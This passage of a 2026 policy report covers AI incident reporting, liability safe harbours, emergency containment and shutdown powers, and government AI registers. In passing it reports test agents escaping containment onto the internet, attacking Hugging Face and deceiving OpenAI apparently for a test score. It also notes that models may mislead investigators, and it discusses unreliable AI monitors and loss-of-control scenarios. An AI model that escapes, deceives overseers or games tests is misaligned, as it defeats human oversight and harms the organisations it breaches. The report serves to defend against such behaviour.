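The third and seventh would change the most. EU law does not require an outside investigation after an incident, nor does it require developers to share lessons routinely. GovAI argues that serious failures could therefore recur elsewhere even when a company reports them. The fifth is less conspicuous but probably the easiest to adopt. Without it, even an investigator with full legal powers might find that the logs no longer exist.

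A US investigator would also need a host institution. CAISSI has staff who can test advanced models, but it also writes guidance that an investigation might find inadequate. Concerns about its independence from the White House, described in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), also set it apart from the NTSB.

### Candour against liability

A good incident report is also useful evidence in a lawsuit because, as Hoefer points out, it may record what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. A safe harbour is a legal promise that a company that reports early and candidly will face reduced penalties, or none, for what it reports.

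The case for one is that companies can have a financial incentive to conceal incidents. Suppose a company expects $20 million in claims from victims if it reports an incident, and a 10% chance of being found out if it stays silent. Silence then costs it $2 million on average. A fine for concealment would have to exceed $180 million to make reporting cheaper, but the maximum for a first violation under the three state laws is $1 million. Companies sometimes report for other reasons, such as their reputation, but a law should not depend on that.

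In this example, a safe harbour that covered only regulators' fines would change little, since the victims' claims are the main cost. Extending it to those claims would make reporting cheap, but at the victims' expense. Better detection avoids that trade-off. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough to make reporting worthwhile. Independent investigators, preserved logs, traceable agents and whistleblower protection all raise that chance.

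Victims are already in a weak position under US law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents for deciding whether an agent's developer or the business using it should pay for the damage it does. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Two proposals in Congress would help victims. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would go further, holding developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

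Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that liability is the best guarantee of safety. A generous safe harbour would weaken that incentive, because a company could save money on containment and then protect itself by reporting promptly.

#### The White House's change of approach

In October the Super Intelligence Force threatened companies that were slow to disclose incidents. On 12 November, at a private White House meeting, it advised federal agencies to go easier on companies that report them, limiting their liability for the next 12 months or longer. An anonymous official said the task force considered the existing criteria for regulatory action over cyber incidents outdated and likely to discourage reporting, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026).

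Accounts of the advice differ on whom it would protect. The Chinese report presents it as an incentive for AI developers. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described relief for companies that are affected by AI-driven attacks and report in good faith. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, mentions operators of critical infrastructure. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, the Chinese report's version would protect OpenAI, while the think tank's would protect Hugging Face. The argument for leniency is much stronger for a victim, which may hesitate to admit that its security was poor, than for the company whose agents broke in.

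In December the advice became a presidential memorandum. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, reports that it eases liability for companies that voluntarily report cyber threats. Agencies now have 12 months to act, whereas in November 12 months was the minimum period of relief. 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, adds that the memorandum covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and that companies must still repair the damage and prevent a recurrence. The memorandum builds on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats with the government. That law's current extension ends on 11 December, a deadline that Constantin (2026) noted in November in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. It is still unclear whether a developer could use the new protection for an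 attack by its own agents.

#### What a fair bargain might contain

Some proposals would shield developers from liability without requiring them to report incidents. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April, SB 3444, would limit lawsuits over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. Tech News Day's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that a developer would have to show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Those reports could be useful, but they describe general precautions. The bill would therefore take away victims' claims in the worst cases without giving investigators an account of what went wrong.

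Aviation's terms are a better starting point. A regulator could waive its own fines for near misses that a developer reports within days, but not for deliberate or repeated violations or for incidents that hurt somebody. Victims could still sue. As with NTSB reports, courts could exclude the investigator's conclusions but admit the underlying facts. To qualify for the waiver, a developer should also have to warn anyone its agents have affected. That rule would have given Services Australia a warning, which no reporting law guarantees.

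Confidentiality needs a similar limit. Early reports may describe flaws that an attacker could still use, which is a good reason to keep them private at first, but that reason weakens once the company has repaired the flaw. The three state laws copy the secrecy of NASA's system but create no equivalent of the NTSB, which publishes a full account of what happened.

### Incidents outside the largest developers

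The state laws would not require a hospital to report that its AI scheduling agent had cancelled patients' operations. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, only the hospital could report the problem. Matias and Zhang note that about half of downloaded agent tools are designed for unconstrained environments, and that most of those can browse the web, control a computer or do similar things.

Requiring every business that uses AI to file detailed reports would be expensive, and most of the reports would be trivial. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) studies reporting systems in other sectors and favours a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Under such a system, a hospital might have to report a serious injury but could choose whether to report a near miss. Matias and Zhang want to make reporting cheaper and set strong rules on conflicts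 of interest. They also warn that there are no standards for analysing AI incidents, and that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead investigators. METR had the same concern about its own AI analysts.

Much of the public record of AI incidents currently comes from the press. The AI Incident Database accepts published reports, usually news articles, from anyone. Editors decide whether an article describes an incident, group articles about the same event, and record who allegedly built and used the system and whom it harmed. In 2024 such databases relied mainly on citizens' submissions, volunteers and irregular donations, according to the *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is more automated, using software to scan news from around the world, select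 articles that appear to describe an incident or hazard, and group those about the same event.

Both are useful for finding examples, but their totals don't measure how often AI causes harm. Journalists write about events that are visible, novel or connected to a famous company. A wrongly refused loan is less likely to make the news than a fake video of a politician, and the applicant may not even know that AI was involved. Editors also have to decide what counts as one event, such as whether to record the 20 visa applications as one entry or 20.

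The totals also don't show how much people use AI. Suppose agents complete a million tasks one year, 1 in 10,000 causes harm, and the press reports 5% of the cases. A database would gain 5 entries. The next year agents complete ten million tasks, 1 in 20,000 causes harm, and the press reports 10% of the cases because public interest has grown. The database gains 50 entries, ten times as many, even though each task is half as likely to cause harm. The number of harmful cases has also risen, from 100 to 500, so media attention explains only part of the increase.

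The same caution applies to the more than 10,000 AI safety incidents that news outlets have recorded since 2014, a count that Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* cites in arguing for a British reporting system. Failures are common enough to study, but the count doesn't measure whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The paper's stronger argument, quoted in ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*, is that government should learn of new harms "not through the news, but through proven processes of incident reporting". To calculate rates, those processes would also have to record how many agents each organisation runs and what they do, including at organisations with no incidents.

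## Emergency response while an incident is under way

An emergency response has to start before anyone knows what caused the incident. The UK government's *Amber Book*, a guide to managing crises, defines response as dealing with an emergency's immediate effects, and recovery as rebuilding and restoring afterwards. When an AI system is causing harm, responders have to confirm that it is the source, judge how serious the harm could become and decide who is in charge. They then stop or isolate the system, protect the people it affects, tell the public what to do and restore the services they switched off.

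### Ten practices for developers

In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend ten voluntary practices in five stages. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the NSA (2026) encourages everyone who uses the most advanced AI to adopt the practices. They align with NIST's general cybersecurity framework, as Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, so a company that already handles break-ins well has done much of the preparation.

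| Stage | Practices | A failure at this stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Agents got onto the internet through flaws in the software meant to keep them off it |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | OpenAI ran its cyber tests without the automatic review that protects its products |
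| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work | OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it |

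To prepare, developers should give each agent only the access its task needs, state the limits of the task in its instructions, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The most important steps for an emergency are to decide beforehand how to respond to defined scenarios, automate the response where possible, and build a way to block or terminate an agent quickly. Developers also need criteria for grading incidents, regular drills, outside auditors and a channel for other organisations to report trouble. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends drawing up a decision tree for containment that covers what staff can isolate without breaking the live service and the consequences of doing nothing. An engineer on duty at 3 am can follow such a plan, but would struggle to weigh those consequences from scratch.

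The agencies made checking the monitors a separate practice because a faulty monitor looks much like one with nothing to report. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies also caution developers against relying only on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models under test. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is too much data for people to read. Human reviewers can realistically examine only samples and whatever the AI monitors flag.

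Stopping an agent abruptly may destroy records that investigators need, but letting it continue prolongs the harm. Saving logs automatically to a separate system removes most of this conflict. The agencies also want developers to have policies for when to take a model or a test offline. If OpenAI had had a firm rule to stop any test whose agents reached the internet without permission, its on-call staff would not have had to make that decision on 27 June.

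Before agents resume work, the developer should verify that its containment holds, and senior executives should decide whether to restart them once they know the risks. Because executives can delay a restart, they are well placed to ask whether anyone has looked for gaps in the containment, though their approval alone won't uncover gaps that the engineers missed.

Reporting comes last in the list, but victims need a warning in the first hours, while they can still change a password or take a server offline.

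### What the victims need

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". A developer that followed all ten practices would contact the organisations its agents had harmed, but the practices are voluntary and give those organisations no right to a warning or to the agent's logs. In the agencies' defence, they were writing for developers, and plenty of ordinary cybersecurity advice exists for victims. But that advice usually assumes a hostile intruder, as the Australian government's procedures did in the Medicare case.

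A checklist for potential victims from the security training organisation SANS includes the question of whether an organisation's response plan covers a breach caused by another company's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its own customers. The most urgent request would be to the developer, since only the developer is likely to know when the AI agent had access, which systems it entered, what data and passwords it took, and whether every copy has stopped.

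The checklist also covers whether defenders could switch to an AI model they control if their usual provider refused to process material from the attack. Some defenders already keep an open-weight model for this, but one team that relied on such a model during a breach acknowledged never having checked it for hidden behaviour. A cheaper precaution is to plant decoys, such as false credentials that no employee has reason to use. A careful human intruder may avoid them, but SANS expects that an agent issuing thousands of commands could trigger one within the first hour.

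### Grading severity

An incident's severity grade determines who is alerted, which powers they may use and how much disruption their response may cause. Until a common scale exists, the US agencies tell each company to create its own. They suggest considering what the agent did and how much it affected systems inside and outside the company.

An incident can rank high on one of these factors and low on the other. A scale based on damage alone would have rated the takeover of OpenAI's internal server as minor, but the attack on Hugging Face began six days later. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was technically trivial but could have misled a murder inquiry. A useful scale therefore has to account for what could happen next as well as what has already happened. It also has to help companies prioritise cases because, according to Johnson, many of their own researchers think hundreds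 or even thousands of agents may have escaped from test environments over the summer.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a scale for far worse events, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. It sorts these events into three classes by how much disruption to infrastructure they justify in response.

| Class | Disruption justified | If an AI system is working against human control | If the cause is accidental |
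|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to a single data centre | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches; points where a human must approve |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Cutting network connections and access to computing | Shutdowns ordered by regulators; splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries |

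An accidental loss of control might resemble a stock-market flash crash, with many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can intervene. For such cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers modelled on the rules that halt share trading during a rapid fall. They trip automatically to give people time to investigate, and they reset quickly. If an AI system is actively resisting control, officials should instead escalate deliberately through increasingly severe measures, each requiring higher authority, and keep them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

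Responders would have to decide early which kind of incident they face, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework does not cover how to do this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit neither category neatly, because they deceived OpenAI but apparently only for a test score.

No known incident of 2026 would rank above class 0, because the companies could stop their own agents. The two higher classes are based on reasoning and comparisons with nuclear strategy, financial markets and power grids, so nobody knows whether the proposed measures would work against an AI system.

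### When a company cannot cope alone

In a 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, Somani and colleagues found no agreed threshold for declaring an emergency. They also concluded that existing tools such as firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough to contain one, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommended that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, define how staff should escalate a problem and train for it regularly. They wanted governments to consider compulsory reporting and to protect employees who disclose risks.

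The events of 2026 support the study's conclusion about escalation more than its conclusion about containment. OpenAI could shut its agents down once its leaders understood the warnings, so the conclusion about containment, the more worrying of the two, is still a forecast.

China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters in its general emergency planning, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In September 2025, a national standards committee also issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services. One advantage of including AI in general emergency planning is that the agencies responsible for floods and epidemics already have people on duty at night and an established chain of command.

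### The cost of containment

Shutting down networks or power to stop an AI system could itself cause a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher warns that class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He adds that even a few days without digital networks could cause severe shocks to supply chains. He suggests that a measure becomes justified when the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the measure would do.

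That rule is simple to apply when responders know what they are facing, but in the first hours they have to work with probabilities. Suppose disconnecting a group of data centres costs $300 million a day, and an AI incident would cause $2 billion of damage if nobody stopped it. If disconnecting them for one day is certain to work, it is worthwhile when the chance that the threat is real is above 15%. If it has only a 50% chance of working, that threshold rises to 30%. If the disconnection must last three days and still has a 50% chance of working, the threshold is 90%.

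The length of a shutdown matters because copies of a contained system may start running again when the power or network returns. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to neutralise the threat before they relax containment, and to restart systems in a restricted "safe mode" while checks continue, although both steps prolong the disruption.

Stockpiles of food and medicine, along with backup power, would make a shutdown easier to survive, which might make leaders more willing to order one when necessary. These preparations would also help after a flood or an ordinary cyberattack, so the money would not be wasted if a class 2 incident never occurred.

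A network shutdown can also cut off the people trying to manage it. According to Security Magazine, during an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025, its public status page failed too, and its staff at first misidentified the cause, partly because communication had broken down. In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and foreign partners issued advice on keeping people informed during outages (Edwards, 2026, *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications*). In an AI incident, responders would need a channel that did not depend on the affected system to tell people which services they could still trust and where to find the next update.

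Somebody also has to be willing to give the order, and an official who expects blame for a false alarm but not for a delay will tend to wait. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told Security Magazine that organisations need very clear rules on who may shut down network access and what political protection those people have.

### Who can order a shutdown

Most of the existing powers come from laws written for other purposes. The table shows the main powers that could apply to a harmful AI system.

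| | Withdrawing a model or suspending a service | Disconnecting a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Export controls on access by foreign nationals | No dedicated power |
| European Union | The Commission, for general-purpose models; national authorities, for high-risk systems | No such power in the AI Act |
| United Kingdom | Export controls on transfers abroad | Proposed in Parliament; temporary emergency regulations might serve |

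#### The United States and the Fable 5 order

The US government has shown that it can take a model offline within hours. At 5.21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). According to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, Anthropic does not collect its users' nationalities, so it could not block only foreigners. By midnight the company had disabled both models for everyone worldwide (R Street, *The Fable Fiasco*).

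The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls its use against an AI model unprecedented. The legal basis is plausible but uncertain, because it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from a person abroad (Harvard Law Review). The facts are also disputed. The government said a trusted partner had shown how to get past a model's safeguards and obtain a cyber weapon, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), but Anthropic said there was no specific national security reason in the letter.

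The department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the two sides negotiated these terms in private, so the next company has no guidance on what might trigger or end such an order. Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

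The order was a fast but imprecise emergency tool. It cut off foreign customers who had done nothing wrong and, because of how Anthropic had built its service, American customers too. Export controls also would not obviously apply to an American company running an American agent at home, however much damage the agent was doing. The state reporting laws do not fill that gap, because they rely on reports and fines.

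The shutdown also showed how exposed ordinary users are. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a legal guide for British businesses, gives the example of an accountancy practice that uses an agent to take on new clients. The practice could manage without the agent for a few days, but losing it for months could be disastrous. Anthropic's standard terms exclude liability for such a suspension. The guide recommends that businesses arrange a second provider or a manual alternative, and use older models where those are good enough, since governments are less likely to order them offline.

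#### Market access in the European Union

The European Commission can fine a provider that refuses its request to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Under Article 79(5) of the AI Act, national authorities can restrict or withdraw a high-risk system if its operator fails to correct a problem in time. NEPIC notes that it is unclear how this would work if the system ran outside the EU but caused harm inside it.

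These powers control which products companies may offer in Europe. They have a firmer legal basis than the American letter, but they are better suited to withdrawing a product that is too dangerous to sell than to stopping an agent that is already doing harm. The authorities will normally have to assess the risk and hear from the company before they act. Withdrawing a whole model would also be excessive if only one customer's agent were at fault.

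#### The gap in the United Kingdom

British export controls resemble the American ones and would not directly stop a British company from using British technology. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make temporary regulations in a grave emergency, which could perhaps cover a data centre, but Parliament passed it long before AI agents were a concern. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told TIME that if something goes really wrong, the government may be "scrambling to find levers". The centre wants ministers to have the power to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models (Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*).

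In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported the amendment but the government had not endorsed it. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would have to give operators as much notice as possible, and operators could challenge the decision in the High Court.

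Judicial review helps guard against mistaken or abusive orders, but an agent could do most of its damage while lawyers prepared their arguments. The law could avoid this delay by letting an order take effect immediately and expire within days unless a court confirmed it.

### A case hour by hour

A hypothetical British medical distributor uses an AI agent to manage hospital orders. The agent relies on a closed model, which an American developer runs on its own computers. The distributor hosts one copy of the agent with a British cloud provider. A contractor hosts other copies with a second British provider and an American one. Early on a Saturday, the agent starts cancelling insulin deliveries, although nobody has told it to.

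| Time | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | Two hospitals notice cancelled orders and call the distributor, which suspects a software fault | A mark on each cancellation showing that an AI agent made it |
| 03:00 | The distributor confirms that the agent is responsible, stops its own copy and saves the logs. The contractor's copies carry on | A list of everyone who runs the agent, and a night-time number for the contractor |
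| 04:00 | The distributor treats the case as an emergency. The American cloud provider logs it as a routine complaint, because its own systems are working | A shared severity scale |
| 05:00 | The second British provider suspends the contractor's account under its terms of service. The American provider wants an instruction from the account holder or a valid legal order. The distributor emails the developer's general support address | A British official with clear authority to order a suspension, and a quick way to obtain an order that binds the American provider |
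| 07:00 | Health officials ask hospitals to check their stocks and share insulin, and tell patients where to get urgent supplies | A lead body that everyone recognises: the health department knows about medicines, the cyber agency about intrusions and the AI Security Institute about agents |
| 09:00 | The developer reads the email and blocks the contractor's access to the model. The last copies stop, but so does the appointment system of an American clinic that uses the same account | An emergency line to the developer, and a way to stop one agent without stopping others |
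| Days 2–3 | Staff restore the orders by hand. The distributor wants its agent back | An agreed test of whether a restart is safe, and someone with the authority to approve it |

Six hours passed between confirming the cause and stopping the last copy. For four of them, the email that could have ended the incident sat unread, much as OpenAI's warning sat in an inbox at Services Australia. A monitored emergency address would have saved more time than a new law. The distributor also spent the first two hours on the contractor and the cloud providers, though only the developer could stop every copy at once.

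Legal authority becomes important when an organisation refuses to help. An English judge can grant an urgent injunction at night, but it does not automatically bind a company in the United States. American officials could try sending an export-control letter, since the contractor is foreign, but they would first need evidence and a reason to treat a shortage of insulin in Britain as their own emergency. No company in this case is acting in bad faith, and the American provider has good reason not to shut down a customer's account at a stranger's request.

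*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a humanitarian worker, asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency, who would speak to the public and who would keep channels open between governments. Those questions take too long to settle during a night like this one. Chatham House recommends that international institutions prepare tools for particular kinds of AI crisis in advance, because improvising everything would probably be too slow. For the medical distributor, one such tool might be a standard, pre-agreed suspension request that lets a cloud provider pause an account for 24 hours without liability while the authorities check the facts.

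### When the model is open-weight

The same incident would be much harder to stop if the agent used an open-weight model, because the contractor could run that model on the cloud providers' machines without any connection to its developer. Calling the developer would then not stop the agent, and the responders would have to persuade each provider separately to shut it down. If the American provider refused until Monday, the cancellations could continue all weekend.

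Cloud providers are identifiable businesses that keep customer records and can shut down what they host. An agent on a company's own server is harder to reach. NEPIC explains that a kill switch on a local machine needs some form of remote access, and works only if the user has not disabled it. The police could seize a server once they found it, but that may take days, and they would need foreign help if it were abroad.

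Legal powers are also much less effective against open-weight models. A regulator can order a developer to withdraw one, which may slow its spread by removing it from the main download sites, but the order does not affect copies people already have. R Street argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and a file that people have copied around the world has none. By contrast, the Fable 5 order took effect within hours because one company controlled access to the model.

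Responders would therefore have to concentrate on protecting the agent's targets. In the insulin case, suppliers could disable the passwords the agent uses and require a phone call before accepting any cancellation. Hospitals could go back to ordering by hand. These measures do not require finding every copy of the agent or using emergency powers, but each organisation has to carry them out itself. A large hospital group with a round-the-clock security team might finish overnight, while a small pharmacy might not hear about the problem until it opened in the morning.

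## Monitoring how governments use AI

A government that uses AI also makes the rules for it and employs many of the people who would investigate any harm it caused. Citizens cannot opt out of a tax office's software the way they can leave a bank whose software they distrust. Because an agency applies the same software to everyone, one mistake can recur in hundreds of thousands of cases before anybody corrects it.

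Scandals in Australia and the Netherlands show how long it can take to correct a harmful government system. Neither involved a modern AI model. The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic, and the Dutch tax office combined strict rules and human officials with an older kind of statistical model that scored applications for risk. They are still useful evidence because official inquiries questioned the people responsible and established what went wrong.

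### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the official inquiry. Its error was a method called income averaging. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, but the department checked them against tax office data that covered a whole year. It divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. An expert who advised the inquiry explained in The Conversation that this assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and others without standard full-time hours.

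Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. The calculation would show a debt even though she had reported everything correctly, and she would have to find old payslips to prove it wrong.

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020, The New Daily (2023) reported.

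The first warning came from inside the government. In January and February 2015, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services told its sister department that the law would need changing, according to the Law Society Journal. The inquiry found that the proposal later put to the cabinet was misleading and did not disclose how officials intended to use averaging. Victims, community organisations and lawyers then objected, and by the end of 2016 public criticism was heavy. Each tribunal ruling settled only one person's debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued even though tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases and several oversight agencies held inquiries.

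The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, and the Federal Court found the Robodebt scheme unlawful late that year. In 2020 the government reduced to zero all debts based on averaging, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The correction came almost five years after the first internal warning and about three years after the public outcry.

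### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2012 the Dutch tax authorities wrongly treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of childcare costs, and treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion, according to NL Times (2020). The authorities stopped these parents' allowance without giving reasons and demanded that they repay past payments. Officials used the risk model to help choose whose applications to check, and the rules then made even the smallest error ruinous. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but the families it selected would still have faced the same rules.

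About 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros each, according to the first parliamentary inquiry (Reuters, 2021). *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024) later put the number of parents wrongly accused from 2004 to 2019 in the tens of thousands, and says social workers removed more than 1,600 of their children from home. In 2025, a special committee raised the number of children to between 2,000 and 3,000. It spoke to 35 children and 61 parents, and concluded that none of those children would have gone into care if the authorities had dealt with the effects of the accusations earlier (*Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price*, Dutch News, 2025).

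Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, fought the tax office for years, and the National Ombudsman criticised the office in 2017. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept up the pressure until a parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers under oath in 2020. The committee found that ministers, civil servants, and even the parliament and judges who should have acted as checks had all played a part in the wrong done to the parents, as reported in Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020).

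The government resigned in January 2021, after pledging at least €30,000 to each family. Three years later, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

### Public inventories

The United States, Britain and the Netherlands publish lists of the AI systems their governments use, and the EU's AI Act provides for a public database.

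| | United States | United Kingdom | Netherlands | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What belongs on the list | AI used by civilian agencies | Algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public | High-risk AI and other "impactful" algorithms | High-risk AI used by public authorities |
| Latest count | 3,611 uses, 445 of them high-impact (2025 inventory) | 136 records from 73 bodies (August 2026) | 675 entries (January 2025) | None yet |
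| Assessment before use | Compulsory for high-impact AI | Records list any assessment made | Entries list any assessment made | Compulsory for most high-risk AI in public services |
| Compliance | Over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information in early 2026 | Ministries met their target for the end of 2025, which left out their public bodies | Auditors found 5% of central government's AI systems on the register in 2024 | No record yet |
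| Main exclusions | Defence, intelligence, software that only follows fixed rules | Details that could harm policing, safety or business, or help people cheat | Algorithms covered by legal exemptions | Military and national security; policing and migration entries are not public |

The American list is the longest, but its growth is hard to interpret. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a rise of 105% in a year, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports nearly 70%. The figures differ because they start from different totals for 2024, and neither measures how much more AI the government uses. NASA, for example, went from 18 entries to 425, and explained that it had started to include research projects.

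Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers fewer systems in more detail. The government had published 125 records by April 2026, according to the OECD, and Tesseract Academy counted 136 in August. Ministries met their target of publishing a record for every qualifying tool they had identified by March 2025. But without an independent count of the tools in use, outsiders can't tell whether the 136 records cover nearly all of them or a small fraction.

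For its 2024 report *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they used. They named 433 systems, of which only about 22 were on the public register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. The government then promised to register all high-risk systems by the end of 2025, but progress was uneven. The Dutch Ministry of Finance reported in a 2025 letter that it had dealt with 39 of the tax service's 84 impactful algorithms. The separate benefits service, which now handles childcare allowances, was not due to finish until 2026.

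Australia requires agencies to publish statements on how they use AI, but many are hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

### Assessments before use

Public inventories list the AI systems a government uses, while impact assessments are supposed to stop bad systems before they start. US agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget known as M-25-21. It sets seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and take feedback from the public.

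The agency's assessment covers what the system is for, whether the data suit that purpose, how the system could affect privacy and civil rights, what it costs and when the agency will reassess it. The assessment includes comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Asking whether the data suited the purpose could have exposed the flaw in Robodebt, since annual tax records were plainly unsuited to a fortnightly benefit.

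M-25-21 would not have applied to Robodebt, because the memo's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The AI Act has a similar exclusion. The British and Dutch registers cover algorithms more broadly, so they are better suited to rule-based systems, which have done the most documented damage. Even where the American assessment applies, the reviewer works for the agency being reviewed. That would have been a weak safeguard in the Robodebt case, where the department had already ignored another department's legal advice.

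The AI Act goes a little further. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. They must describe who will be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and how people can complain, then send the results to the national supervisor. The Commission has proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which include these duties.

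#### What happened at the American deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the seven practices to each high-impact system or stop using it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that the inventories published by then lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use. According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, agencies reported a completed impact assessment for 37 of the 445 high-impact systems and an established appeal process for 16. These counts overstate the problem, because agencies had to answer these questions only for systems already in use, and a blank does not prove that an agency did nothing.

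The deadline led some agencies to act. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for all 90 of its high-impact systems in use, and took four others out of use. The Labor Department said it had paused or stopped everything that fell short. But the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update when FedScoop published *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* later that month.

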